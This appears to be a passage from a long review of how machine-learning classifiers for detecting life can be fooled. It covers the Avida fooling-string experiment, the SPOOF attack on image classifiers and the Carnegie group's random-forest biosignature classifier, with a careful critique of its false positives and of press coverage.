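Kipping would divide the surveyed planets into two groups, one much more likely to have life than the other, and compare the number of positives. If non-living processes produce the signal equally often in both groups, a difference in positives points to life. By his calculation, a survey of 24 planets would give strong evidence for life in 24% of the possible outcomes, and a survey of 76 or more would do so in at least half. A classifier could spoil the comparison by making more mistakes on one group than on the other.

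### Random strings and repetitive ones

The random walk, which accepted every change, resembles chance encounters more closely than the greedy search does. Its best score per run averaged only 19% from random starts and 29% from uniform starts.

Those averages describe the best of hundreds of strings, so they don't mean a typical string had a 19% chance of fooling the network. If the 300 strings in a run were independent, and each either fooled the network completely or not at all, an average of 19% would mean that about 0.07% of strings fooled it. The strings weren't independent, since each differed from the last by one letter. Still, this estimate is close to the 0.055% from the test set, a different part of the experiment.

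The random walk also resembles what a mission might do. If a probe measures hundreds of samples, ranks them by a classifier's score and sends home the top one, it has selected for a high score, even though the samples formed by chance. This selection is far weaker than the greedy search, but it would make the top-ranked sample much more likely to be a false positive than one picked at random.

Uniform strings, such as ggggggggg, are more worrying. None of the 26 can replicate, yet the network's average confidence in them was 0.1375 before any search began. The average for the random starting strings was 0 to four decimal places. Three scores of 1, one a little over 0.5, and 22 of 0 would produce the uniform strings' average, but Gupta and Adami report only the average, so the actual scores may have been more spread out.

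The average confidence of 0.1375 is about 250 times the error rate of one in 1,800 on random strings. This comparison is crude because it sets an average confidence against a count of errors, and because 26 strings is a small sample. The uniform strings also explain most of the difference between the two random-walk results, since runs that started from them had a head start.

Natural samples are not random mixtures of all possible chemicals. Crystals repeat the same arrangement, and non-living reactions tend to produce large amounts of a few simple products. If a classifier handles repetitive inputs much worse than random ones, testing it on random inputs will make it look more reliable than it is. But natural samples may be non-random in ways that cause no errors, and most of the 26 strings may have caused none. The Avida results don't show which kind of non-randomness is more common on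 other worlds, but they are a reason to doubt that an error rate measured on one kind of sample will hold for another.

### Whether the fooling strings are out-of-distribution

Gupta and Adami blame the failure on out-of-distribution inputs. Gough (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life*, illustrates the idea with a horse shown to a system that has learned to recognise only cats and dogs. The fooling strings don't fit this analogy very well. A horse had no chance of being in that system's training set, but the non-replicators in the network's training set were selected at random from the whole space, so every string that later fooled it was as likely to be included as any other non-replicator.

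The network had probably trained on plenty of strings about as close to a replicator as the ones that fooled it. Strings one or two changes from a replicator were too rare to turn up in training, but most of the fooling strings were three or four changes away. Based on the number of possible changes in C G and Adami's formula, up to about 250 of the 28,936 non-replicators in the training set were three changes from a replicator, and up to about 9,500 were four changes away. These are upper limits because replicators cluster together and share many of their neighbours.

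The network had probably also seen a few strings that were just as deceptive. At an error rate of 0.055%, a network trained on a different random selection would have wrongly accepted about 16 of those 28,936 strings. Correcting these 16 errors might also prevent errors on some similar strings, but there are about 3 billion deceptive strings.

The letters in the fooling strings suggest why the network misclassified them. C G and colleagues found both the fg and the hc type among replicators of eight instructions. About three-quarters of these replicators contain b, f and g, the rest contain c, h and r, and no cluster includes both types. The four most common fooling strings all combine c with f or g. Replicators of nine instructions have an extra position, so such a mixture doesn't necessarily stop them from replicating. But signs of both types together seem to have raised the network's score,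 whether or not they belonged to the same working program.

These strings are therefore better described as rare combinations of familiar parts. Software might flag a truly foreign input as "unknown," as Scharf suggests in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* Strings made of familiar letters in familiar places would be harder to catch that way, so training needs better negative examples.

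Samples from another planet could be foreign in the stronger sense, because their chemistry had no chance of entering the training set. The experiment hardly tests that case. The closest it comes is the 26 uniform strings, which a random sample would almost never include, and the network did badly on them. The real danger could therefore be greater than the 0.055% error rate implies, as Adami believes, but most of the evidence for this comes from those few strings.

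### How the press described the result

Several news stories mistakenly reported the 150 queries as 150 changes. Popular Science wrote of "150 tiny shifts" in the code, and Gough of "150 tweaks", although his next sentence quotes the researchers' phrase, "150 model queries". RBC-Ukraine's *How 150 lines of code tricked AI into discovering alien life* was the furthest off, since the programs were only nine instructions long. Making 150 changes to such a program would mean replacing each instruction more than 16 times on average. Adami's figure is about 15 changes, so the mistake makes the network seem harder to fool than it was.

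A subtler error began with the university release. Smith writes that the results looked "far less impressive" when the researchers tested the network on examples it had never seen, and Popular Science repeats this. But the network also achieved its 99.97% accuracy on unseen examples. It did well on new strings drawn at random and badly on new strings that the search had selected for their high scores. Readers who miss this will conclude that the network fails on anything unfamiliar, a much worse failure than Gupta and Adami found.

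Some of the other errors are small. Gough gives the accuracy as 99.7%, which implies an error rate ten times too high. *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* describes the living and non-living programs as having very similar code, but nearly all the non-living ones lack at least one essential instruction. Popular Science claims that AI is easier to fool than its human operators, but no people took part in the study. RBC-Ukraine changed Adami's "substantial" likelihood to "extremely high" and placed the combinations that fool the detector in "the real world".

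The researchers are partly responsible for the impression that the AI had examined physical material. In their abstract, which Cowing reprinted in September, they refer to "the analyzed sample" and warn that AI methods are "likely to yield significant false positives" in extraterrestrial samples. Someone who read only the abstract could easily miss that every sample was a string of nine letters.

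### What the researchers concede and plan to test

The body of the paper is more careful than the abstract. Gupta and Adami write that, for instruments that record mass spectra, their study "can only suggest a vulnerability, but certainly does not indicate it." In their conclusion, they warn of damage to public confidence in space missions *if* the weakness carries over to the search for life. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the abstract's "likely", and the evidence supports the more careful wording.

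They propose to try the same kind of attack on py-GC-MS data. Gupta said in the release that they would retrain their model on real-world data and see how easy it is to deceive, and Adami described the same plan to Cooper. No results from this test seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

A search that alters a spectrum one number at a time may fool the classifier with a pattern that no mixture of chemicals could produce. Avida doesn't have this problem, because every string of nine letters is a program that someone could write and run. To learn how often real samples would cause false alarms, researchers would also need to measure kinds of non-living material that they had left out of the training set, and count how many the classifier labeled as living.

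## Image classifiers that see objects in near-empty pictures

The search that fooled the Avida network came from work on photographs. Gupta and Adami, with their colleague Emily Dolson, had already tried almost the same procedure on image classifiers, using an idea from an experiment more than ten years old. Images have no complete catalogue of correct answers, as Avida does, but they hardly need one, because anyone can see that a black square with some coloured dots is not a spaniel.

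### Evolved patterns

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, worked mainly with AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort images into 1,000 categories. Their program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. At each step it picked one of these images, mutated it and had AlexNet score the result for all 1,000 categories. The new image replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher.

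The outcome depended on how the program stored an image. When it mutated every pixel separately, the images looked like television static, and median confidence across the categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories passed 99%. In other runs, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Median confidence in those runs was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs, but most of the patterns still didn't look like any recognisable object.

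The pictures did contain features of the objects AlexNet reported. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeated one such feature, and erasing the extra copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. A network that had learned how the parts of a fox fit together should be less confident when a picture has dozens of fox ears. AlexNet seems to have learned the parts but not how they are arranged, much as the Avida network accepted programs that contained familiar letters but could not copy themselves.

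Some of the patterns also fooled networks they had not evolved on. AlexNet gave the intended label to about a fifth of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, which has a different design. These images must contain features that both networks had learned from the same photographs, so classifiers with the same training data can share a false positive.

### SPOOF, step by step

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reduced the search to a few lines of code:

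1. Start with a black image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 150,528 numbers, all zero.
2. Choose a target category and query the classifier for its confidence in that category.
3. Pick one pixel and one of its three colours at random, and set that value to a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Query the classifier again. Keep the change if confidence in the target has risen, and undo it otherwise.
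5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has used 50,000 queries.

They ran this for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on AlexNet, the deeper ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer and the newest of the three.

| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Success rate | Pixels changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
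| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The images are close to empty. On ResNet-50, 1.25% of the pixels is about 630 dots on a black square.

The success rate is the share of categories in which the search fooled the classifier. Success evidently doesn't require high confidence, since when the researchers repeated the 2014 static experiment on AlexNet, they counted 65% of categories as successes at a median confidence of 26%. It probably requires only that the target category score higher than the other 999.

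AlexNet and ResNet-50 also resisted in some categories, which the medians don't show. AlexNet's mean was only 75%, so the lower-scoring half of the categories must have averaged a little over 50%. The same calculation gives about 60% for ResNet-50. Only ViT-B/16 failed almost uniformly, and it failed quickly, reaching a median of 95% after 13,700 queries.

Static fooled AlexNet more effectively than the 2014 experiment had suggested. That experiment allowed about 8,000 queries per category and reached a median confidence of 26%. With 50,000 queries, the same method reached 99.91%. The early result mostly reflected how soon the search stopped, so the random forest's resistance to 300 queries in the Avida experiment may also reflect a short search.

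SPOOF worked nearly as well from a white canvas as from a black one. It did worst when it started from random colours, and ResNet-50 was then the hardest classifier to fool. Random starts did not hinder the Avida search in this way.

### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier on the images that fooled it, labeled as fakes. Gupta and colleagues added 12,000 fooling images per classifier as a 1,001st category, then attacked the retrained classifiers.

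SPOOF still fooled the retrained classifiers, though it needed more queries. Median confidence reached 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16. These figures are higher than before retraining because the researchers had raised the limit to 150,000 queries, not because retraining weakened the classifiers. Most of the older attacks also still worked. The exception was static on ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. On the same network, confidence in the patterned images rose from 52% to 60%.

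The researchers conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience". That conclusion is too broad, because they retrained only the final layer. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a set of features, and the final layer weighs those features to score the categories. If the earlier layers produce much the same features for a few hundred dots as for a spaniel, retraining the final layer can do little to help the network tell them apart.

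Nguyen and colleagues had trained a new network with the extra category, and the median confidence for patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the same remedy failed on a smaller network that read handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still produced meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The researchers suspect that their patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures from the same kind of pattern generator in the fake category. It had learned to detect a style of image, so its resistance might not extend to SPOOF's dots.

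### Why confidence can be high far from real data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these classifiers learn only where to divide the categories. A classifier trained on apples and shoes has to find a boundary between them, but it doesn't have to learn how little of the apple side contains apples. An input on that side, far from the boundary and from every real apple, can therefore get a higher score for "apple" than a real apple does.

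Gupta and Adami also point out that even if each of the 150,528 values in an image could only be on or off, the number of possible images would have more than 45,000 digits, whereas the training set had 1.3 million photographs. Almost all the images the classifier could be asked to label are therefore ones it has never seen. This explains why there is so much room for errors, but not why the classifier would be confident when it makes them.

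For one common type of network, there is a proof. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network behaves like a patchwork of linear formulas. Take an input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Beyond some point the input stays within a single patch, where the score of each category k is a straight line, αg<sub>k</sub> + a<sub>k</sub>. The confidence in the category with the steepest line is then:

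confidence = 1 ÷ [1 + Σ e^(α(g<sub>l</sub> − g<sub>k</sub>) + a<sub>l</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>)]

The sum runs over all the other categories l. Since g<sub>l</sub> is smaller than g<sub>k</sub>, every term shrinks towards zero as α grows, so confidence approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, whatever the input shows.

The proof doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on small photographs was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident in 99.9% of these images. The proof is less relevant to Avida, where no string of nine letters can be very far from the others. It doesn't cover random forests. A forest's output stops changing once an input is beyond all its thresholds, although it may stop at a high value.

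Recent measurements support the idea that image classifiers are confident across enormous regions of image space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, repeatedly adjusted random noise until a network became confident that it belonged to a chosen category, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard ResNet-50, they varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs of one category vary in about 20.

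The measurement shows that confident regions are easy to reach from almost any starting image, which is what a search like SPOOF needs. It doesn't show that most images already fool the network, because the samples began as noise, which varies in every direction, and a short adjustment would not change that. The size of the regions also depends on the network. On small photographs with 3,072 values, the figure was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the networks best at resisting deceptive changes, compared with about 10 for real photographs. A few of the images from those resistant networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

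Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, extended the search to encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with captions or other images. They started from a white canvas and changed less than 1% of its values on average. The encoder OpenCLIP matched the resulting image to its intended category over 999 others in 94.1% of cases. For DINOv3, which learned from images alone, the figure was 85.8%. One canvas with a few dots scored higher as an Irish water spaniel than real photographs of the breed. Blank canvases and randomly placed dots did not have this effect, and images made for one encoder worked poorly on the other.

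### From 150,528 values to nine

Researchers tested every possible nine-letter program in Avida, but nobody can test every possible image, so the share of images that would fool ResNet-50 is unknown. Most of the false positives in Avida were also close to a real replicator, whereas SPOOF's images look nothing like photographs.

The chemical data from ancient rocks have 8,149 values per sample, which puts them between Avida programs and images in size. They also differ from SPOOF images because one compound in a real sample affects many values of a spectrum at once, while SPOOF can set each pixel independently. Random dots failed to fool the classifiers, which also suggests that a sample would rarely resemble a SPOOF image by accident. Images of real but unfamiliar things are a better guide to what a mission might find.

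### Unfamiliar images that nobody designed to deceive

Networks are often less confident about such images than the fooling experiments suggest. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, with inputs such as sketches of objects the networks had been trained to recognize in photographs. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to one constant answer. This was roughly the answer a network would give without using the input, based only on how common each category was in training.

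They trace this to weaker signals inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs match the learned features poorly, so the constants that the network adds at each layer dominate its output. Inputs designed to deceive the network produced stronger signals than real inputs did. This reconciles much of the evidence, because a search for fooling inputs selects those that escape the general tendency.

This shift toward caution may be small, however. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the average confidence of two networks trained on ten categories of small photographs. They had also trained one of the networks to be unsure about artificial images that blend features of different categories.

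| Input | Standard network | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten categories | 98% | 95% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 84% | 13% |
| Photographs from a set of 100 other categories | 86% | 65% |
| Random noise | 86% | 16% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 99% | 26% |

A fully cautious answer would be 10% for each category. The standard network's confidence fell on house numbers, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it still averaged 84%, even though the images belonged to none of its categories and nobody had chosen them to fool it. The extra training helped a great deal, but it raised the error rate on familiar photographs from 5.8% to 7.5%. It helped least with photographs of other things, which are probably the closest match to an unfamiliar rock.

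The choice of training examples matters, as it did in Avida. Hein and colleagues trained a similar network to give random noise low confidence scores. Its confidence in such noise dropped to 10%, but a search could still find noise that scored 98.5%. When they trained the network on the most deceptive noise they could find, the score for noise found by searching fell to 11%.

A network that falls back on a cautious answer for unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues describe, could still cause problems in a search for life. If half of its training samples were biotic, that answer would be a confidence of 0.5 in life, not a firm "no". Some unfamiliar inputs may also move the score away from this cautious value. When Kang and colleagues added speckles to photographs of faces, an age-estimation network produced higher and higher estimates, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture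 as wrinkles. A lifeless rock could similarly raise a detector's score if it shared a chemical feature with the living samples used in training.

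## The Carnegie classifier for rocks, fossils and meteorites

Gupta and Adami direct their warning at a classifier from a group around Robert Hazen, a mineralogist at the Carnegie Institution for Science in Washington. All three papers they cite for AI that separates biotic from abiotic samples come from this group. The group has used its classifier on leaves, teeth, coal, meteorites and the carbon residue of some of the oldest rocks on Earth. Michael Wong, first author of the newest paper, would like to use it on other planets too. "Our approach could run on board a rover," he says in Scientific American's *AI Uncovers Oldest-Ever Molecular Evidence of Photosynthesis*.

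The classifier makes mistakes far more often than the Avida network did on its test set, but it is much less confident in them than that network was about the fooling strings. The group has published many of these mistakes, including the lifeless materials that scored as biotic and their scores.

### From a speck of rock to a grid of numbers

The method is based on the hypothesis, described in a Carnegie Science release, that living things make a few kinds of molecules in large amounts because each has a function, while abiotic mixtures are more random. Heat and time break the molecules in an old rock into small pieces, but the mixture of pieces may still preserve some of this pattern.

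Wong, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks identified by pyrolysis–GC–MS*, measured each sample in four steps:

1. If the sample was a meteorite or an ancient rock, they first dissolved its minerals in acid to concentrate the carbon-rich material.
2. They put 10 to 100 micrograms in a quartz tube and heated it to 610 °C in little more than a second. This is pyrolysis, which breaks large molecules into fragments that can travel as vapour.
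3. Helium carried the vapour through a 30-metre column in an oven that warmed slowly from 50 to 300 °C. Different compounds take different times to get through, and the more volatile ones generally come out first. This is gas chromatography.
4. A beam of electrons hit each compound as it came out, breaking it up again and giving the pieces an electric charge. The mass spectrometer then sorted the pieces by mass-to-charge ratio, which for most of them is simply their mass.

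The result is a grid of 489,240 cells, with 3,240 time steps as rows and the 151 whole-number masses from 50 to 200 as columns. Each cell holds the signal's intensity at one time and one mass, and many cells are zero. The researchers don't need to identify any of the compounds.

Software then smooths the signals, subtracts the background and rescales the intensities to between 0 and 1. It keeps only peaks that stand well above the noise, and drops cells that barely differ between samples or nearly duplicate other cells. This leaves the 8,149 numbers per sample that Gupta and Adami mention. Only 272 of the samples had labels for training and testing, or about one labelled sample for every 30 of those numbers. With so few labelled samples and so many numbers for each, many boundaries between "biotic" and "abiotic" would fit the data equally well.

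### How tree votes become a probability

The group's main classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the signal in a particular cell is above 0.2, and then votes for one of two categories. The trees' votes differ because the software builds each tree from a different random draw of samples and chooses its tests from different random sets of cells.

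Wong and colleagues call the share of votes the class probability. In a comparison of leaves with meteorites, for example, a sample with 763 votes for "meteorite" and 237 for "plant" has a meteorite probability of 0.763. A sample above 0.50 is classified as a meteorite, but the researchers consider a result reliable only if it is above 0.60 or below 0.40.

Despite its name, the class probability is a confidence score like the others. It measures agreement among trees that all learned from the same examples.

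### The first version and its error rate

*A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning* (Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with 134 samples known to be biotic or abiotic. The classifier told the two kinds apart with about 90% accuracy.

Carnegie Science's *With help of A.I. we may soon know if life existed* called the result the "holy grail of astrobiology" and a simple, reliable test for life on other planets. A test that is wrong one time in ten is hard to call reliable, especially where life is rare. The abiotic samples also included pure laboratory chemicals, such as amino acids. A single pure chemical should be fairly easy to tell from a tooth or a leaf, just as most random Avida strings were easy to tell from replicators.

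The group then compared a random forest with logistic regression, a support vector machine and XGBoost (XGB in the Avida study) in *Detecting Biosignatures in Complex Molecular Mixtures From Pyrolysis‐Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry Data* (Hystad, Cleaves and colleagues, 2025). They used 150 samples, 16 of them new, according to the code notes in Hystad's *Biosignature Detection with Py GC-MS Data using Machine Learning*. Accuracy was between 86% and 89%. The slight drop from 2023 may reflect a stricter test, in which the researchers tuned each classifier on some samples and measured its accuracy on others.

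All four methods did about equally well. The same four types also had nearly identical accuracy in Avida, but the random forest resisted the fooling search there far better than the other three. If real chemical data behave similarly, the random forest would also be the hardest of the four to fool, though Wong and colleagues picked it because it is accurate, quick to run and relatively easy to interpret.

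### Three versions with the same lifeless samples

For the November 2025 study, Wong and colleagues collected 406 samples and sorted 272 of them into nine categories, such as modern animals, leaves, coal and meteorites. Most of the rest were ancient rocks containing carbon of uncertain origin. The researchers trained three classifiers to tell biotic samples from abiotic ones. Each classifier was trained on a different set of biotic samples but the same 77 abiotic samples, which were 42 meteorites and 35 laboratory-made mixtures.

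| Biotic samples | Biotic samples classified correctly | Abiotic samples classified as biotic | Abiotic samples scoring above 0.60 | Accuracy in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern plants and animals | 95 of 97 | 1 of 77 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Mixed fossils (coal, wood, shale and chert) | 83 of 87 | 8 of 77 | 1 | 92.7% |
| Shale and chert only | 89 of 89 | 18 of 77 | 5 | 91.6% |

The counts in the table are probably fair, even though they combine training samples with test samples, which normally makes a classifier look better than it is. A random forest usually classifies its own training samples almost perfectly, but these forests did no better on training samples than on test samples. The team probably scored each training sample using only the trees that were not trained on it. The cross-validation results in the last column support this. In cross-validation, researchers divide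 the samples into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

The 98% figure that Gupta and Adami quote, and Carnegie Science puts in its release, applies only to modern life. The version of the classifier behind that figure is of little use for ancient rocks. When Wong and colleagues tried it on 49 samples of coal, fossil wood and similar material, it classified 34 as abiotic. They explain that a random forest can't correctly classify types of sample missing from its training set.

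The coal result is the best evidence so far that Gupta and Adami's concern applies to real chemistry. Nobody had searched for samples that would fool the classifier, but coal was unfamiliar to it, and accuracy dropped from 98% to 31%. These errors were false negatives, in which the classifier failed to recognise life, and the paper doesn't give their scores. They show that accuracy on familiar samples is a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that unfamiliar lifeless samples tend to score as biotic.

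### Lifeless samples that scored as biotic

The three versions made 27 false-positive errors between them, some possibly on the same samples. These are the seven for which the paper gives a score:

| Lifeless sample | Biotic score | Biotic samples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sugars and other products of formaldehyde (the formose reaction) | 0.67 | Mixed fossils |
| Sutter's Mill meteorite | 0.63 | Shale and chert |
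| Tissint, a meteorite from Mars | 0.62 | Shale and chert |
| Y 86720 meteorite | 0.61 | Shale and chert |
| Polystyrene | 0.61 | Shale and chert |
| Kraton, a synthetic rubber | 0.61 | Shale and chert |
| Amino acids heated with sugars (the Maillard reaction) | 0.56 | Modern plants and animals |

None of these scores is close to the 100% confidence of the Avida network, and the other 20 errors had scores of 0.60 or less. On real lifeless samples that were not selected to mislead it, the classifier made some errors, but none with near-total confidence. This is only partly reassuring, because genuine ancient life also received modest scores. Of the 87 mixed fossils, 17 scored 0.60 or less.

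The version trained on shale and chert wrongly classified 23% of the abiotic samples as biotic. All its biotic samples were old sedimentary rocks from Earth, and all its abiotic samples were meteorites or laboratory products. A random forest could separate the two groups by detecting old, heat-altered carbon, whether or not life had produced it. The errors somewhat support this explanation, since shock had heated all three meteorites in the table.

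Wong and colleagues applied this version to 42 rocks of unknown origin, and it classified all of them as biotic. They may all be biotic, but a classifier that only detected old Earth rocks would have given the same result. This objection applies less to the mixed-fossil version, which classified only 21 of 45 rocks more than 2.5 billion years old as biotic.

The obvious way to settle the matter would be to add ancient rocks from Earth whose carbon is known to be abiotic, but the group has none. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that it is hard to be sure any carbon that old is abiotic. They suggest making substitutes with Fischer–Tropsch reactions, which build hydrocarbons from carbon monoxide and hydrogen and may resemble reactions around deep hot springs. *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples* (Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues,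 2025) notes that well-studied extraterrestrial samples are also scarce, which limits the methods researchers can use.

Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem either. It leaves out samples at random, so when one formose product is in the test set, most of the other five are probably in the training set. A harder test would leave out all the formose products, or all 42 meteorites, and count how many the classifier classified as biotic. Wong and colleagues have published their data files and code, so other researchers could run this test without new measurements.

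### The 3.33-billion-year-old chert

To guard against false positives, Wong and colleagues call an ancient rock "likely" biotic only if it scores at least 0.60 with both the mixed-fossil version and the shale-and-chert version. None of the 77 abiotic samples meets this standard, so each high-scoring abiotic sample in the table must have scored below 0.60 with at least one of the two.

Eleven rocks of unknown origin passed. The oldest were two of three samples from the Josefsdal Chert, a hard sedimentary rock in South Africa that formed 3.33 billion years ago. Before this study, no one had found convincing molecular traces of life in rocks older than about 1.7 billion years.

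The two Josefsdal samples scored 0.68 and 0.65 with the mixed-fossil version, about the same as the lifeless formose product at 0.67. With the shale-and-chert version, they scored 0.77 and 0.74, well above the highest abiotic score of 0.63. Much of the evidence that these samples are biological therefore comes from the version that produced the most false positives.

Zero false positives among 77 samples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a true rate of almost 4% would still produce none in 77 about one time in 20. Both versions had also learned from those 77 samples, so they were not a fresh test. But even if all 42 unknown rocks were lifeless, a rate of 4% would falsely flag about two of them on average, not eleven. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the eleven. It is harder to rule out some kind of ancient abiotic chemistry that meteorites and laboratory mixtures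 don't represent.

Meteorites are a concern at Josefsdal because other researchers have reported extraterrestrial carbon in a layer of the same chert. Wong and colleagues respond that they trained the classifier on meteorites and are confident that most of the carbon in their sample didn't come from one. This is reasonable for ordinary meteorites, since none of the 42 passed the double test.

The researchers did not apply their rule consistently. In their discussion, they list 3.51-billion-year-old rocks from the Singhbhum Craton in India among those with the earliest molecular evidence of life. But one of the two samples from there scored only 0.61 with the mixed-fossil version, and neither is among the eleven that passed both.

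Something similar happened with the separate classifier the group trained to detect photosynthesis. The five samples from the Gamohaan Formation in South Africa scored between 0.54 and 0.58, below the group's threshold of 0.60. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results "suggestive", but they also list the formation's photosynthetic origin as a key finding. Carnegie Science then includes it among the "clear positives".

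The meaning of a high score depends on what researchers already know about a rock. With the mixed-fossil version, 70 of 87 biotic samples scored above 0.60, compared with one of 77 abiotic samples. A score above 0.60 therefore multiplies the odds of life by about 60, but this figure is very rough because it is based on a single false positive. The corresponding figure for the Avida network with random strings was about 1,800.

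On Earth, a score that multiplies the odds of a biotic origin by 60 can be convincing, because other evidence, such as fossil structures and carbon isotopes, already suggests that life existed 3.33 billion years ago. Hazen says in *Interpreting Life's Earliest Chemical Traces* (Thomas, 2026) that the results "merely support what paleontologists have long known". On a planet where one sample in 1,000 contained traces of life, a sample with the same score would have only about a 6% chance of being biotic.

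The scores also decline with age. The mixed-fossil version classified 93% of rocks from roughly the last 540 million years as biotic, 73% of those between 540 million and 2.5 billion years old, and 47% of those older than 2.5 billion years. Carnegie Science describes the last figure as the share that "retained detectable evidence of life", which assumes that all of the oldest rocks once had some. Wong and colleagues think decay may explain the trend but can't rule out that the oldest rocks contain more abiotic carbon. Linda Kah, a geochemist at the University of Tennessee who was not involved in the study, raises the same possibility in Scientific American.

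### Animal fossils classified as meteorites

Before combining categories, Wong and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of the nine categories. Accuracy was at least 90% for 25 pairs. The classifier failed on nine pairs, including animal fossils and meteorites, where it classified eight of nine fossils as meteorites.

The errors probably occurred because there were 42 meteorites and only nine fossils, not because trilobites closely resemble meteorites. A classifier that labeled every sample a meteorite would be right for 42 of 51, or 82%. A random forest trained to make as few errors as possible can end up doing nearly the same thing. All nine failures involved either the animal fossils or the fungi, the two smallest categories.

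Here the imbalance made the classifier miss life, but imbalance can also cause false positives. Of the 272 labelled samples, 195 are biotic and 77 are abiotic, so a single classifier trained on all of them would be more likely to label doubtful samples "biotic". The three versions avoid most of this problem because their groups are similar in size. Imbalance can't explain why the shale-and-chert version produced more than twice as many false positives as the mixed-fossil version, since the two had almost the same number of biotic samples.

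Hazen told Thomas that the group intends to fix the imbalance in its next, much larger study, for which it hopes to gather more than 1,000 specimens, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Reveals Signs of Early Life in 3.3-Billion-Year-Old Rocks*. Wong and colleagues also suggest training on only the most informative samples of the larger category, or moving the 0.50 threshold. These corrections would help with categories that have too few samples, but not with a kind of lifeless chemistry that has none.

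### Fingerprints, algae and a different instrument

Many of the samples contained palmitic and stearic acid, two fatty acids found in fingerprints and in the coating of plastic sample bags. Wong and colleagues discarded the data recorded after these acids emerge from the column, but related compounds still affect the data they kept.

The Carnegie group argues that contamination poses little risk as long as it isn't confined to one category. If leaves and meteorites both carry fingerprints, the random forest can't use fingerprints to tell them apart. That protects the training, but a new sample could be much more contaminated than anything in the training set. The group is now adding measured amounts of contaminants to training samples to find out how much they matter.

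The photosynthesis classifier gave the outside of a sea squirt, an animal that lives attached to the seabed, a photosynthetic score of 0.71, and the soft tissue inside a score of 0.33. The researchers had labelled both as non-photosynthetic, but later learned that algae often grow on sea squirts. The classifier also labelled a wasp's nest photosynthetic, and the nest turned out to be made of chewed wood. Hazen told Thomas that the method had "corrected our own errors".

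He may well be right about both, although Wong and colleagues report only that sea squirts often carry algae, not that anyone found algae on this one. But if a coating of algae can change the result for an animal, a coating of modern microbes might do the same for a lifeless rock. Researchers are also more likely to look for an explanation when a classifier contradicts their labels than when it agrees with them. Contamination that produces the expected label could easily go unnoticed, which would make the measured accuracy too high.

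Sample preparation could mislead a classifier in a similar way. Wong and colleagues used the same acid procedure for every sample that needed it, so the treatment should not help the classifier separate ancient rocks from meteorites. But modern leaves and animal tissue presumably needed no acid, so some of the 98% accuracy for modern life may come from detecting which samples had been treated.

In 2023 the group hoped to apply its method to data from Curiosity, which carries a py-GC-MS instrument on Mars. But each of the 8,149 numbers belongs to a particular time and mass, and the time depends on the column and on how fast the oven warms up. All 406 samples went through the same type of column on the same heating schedule. On an instrument with a different column, the same compound could come out at a different time and land in a different cell of the grid. Researchers would have to realign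 the data or retrain the classifier on samples measured with a copy of the rover's instrument.

### What the trees respond to

After the 2023 paper, Live Science's *Scientists created AI that could detect alien life* reported that the researchers were not entirely sure how their program worked and described such systems as black boxes. Scientists normally check a biosignature for false positives by asking what else could produce it, which they can't do if they don't know what the signature is.

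Hystad and colleagues have since identified the combinations of time and mass that contribute most to the classification. These signals are common and strong in biotic samples and rare in most abiotic ones, and their pattern differs between modern life and geologically altered remains. The method is therefore less of a black box than Live Science suggested. But a time and a mass don't identify a molecule, since many compounds break into pieces of the same mass. Until chemists work out which compounds produce the most important signals, they can't check whether some lifeless reaction would also make those compounds.

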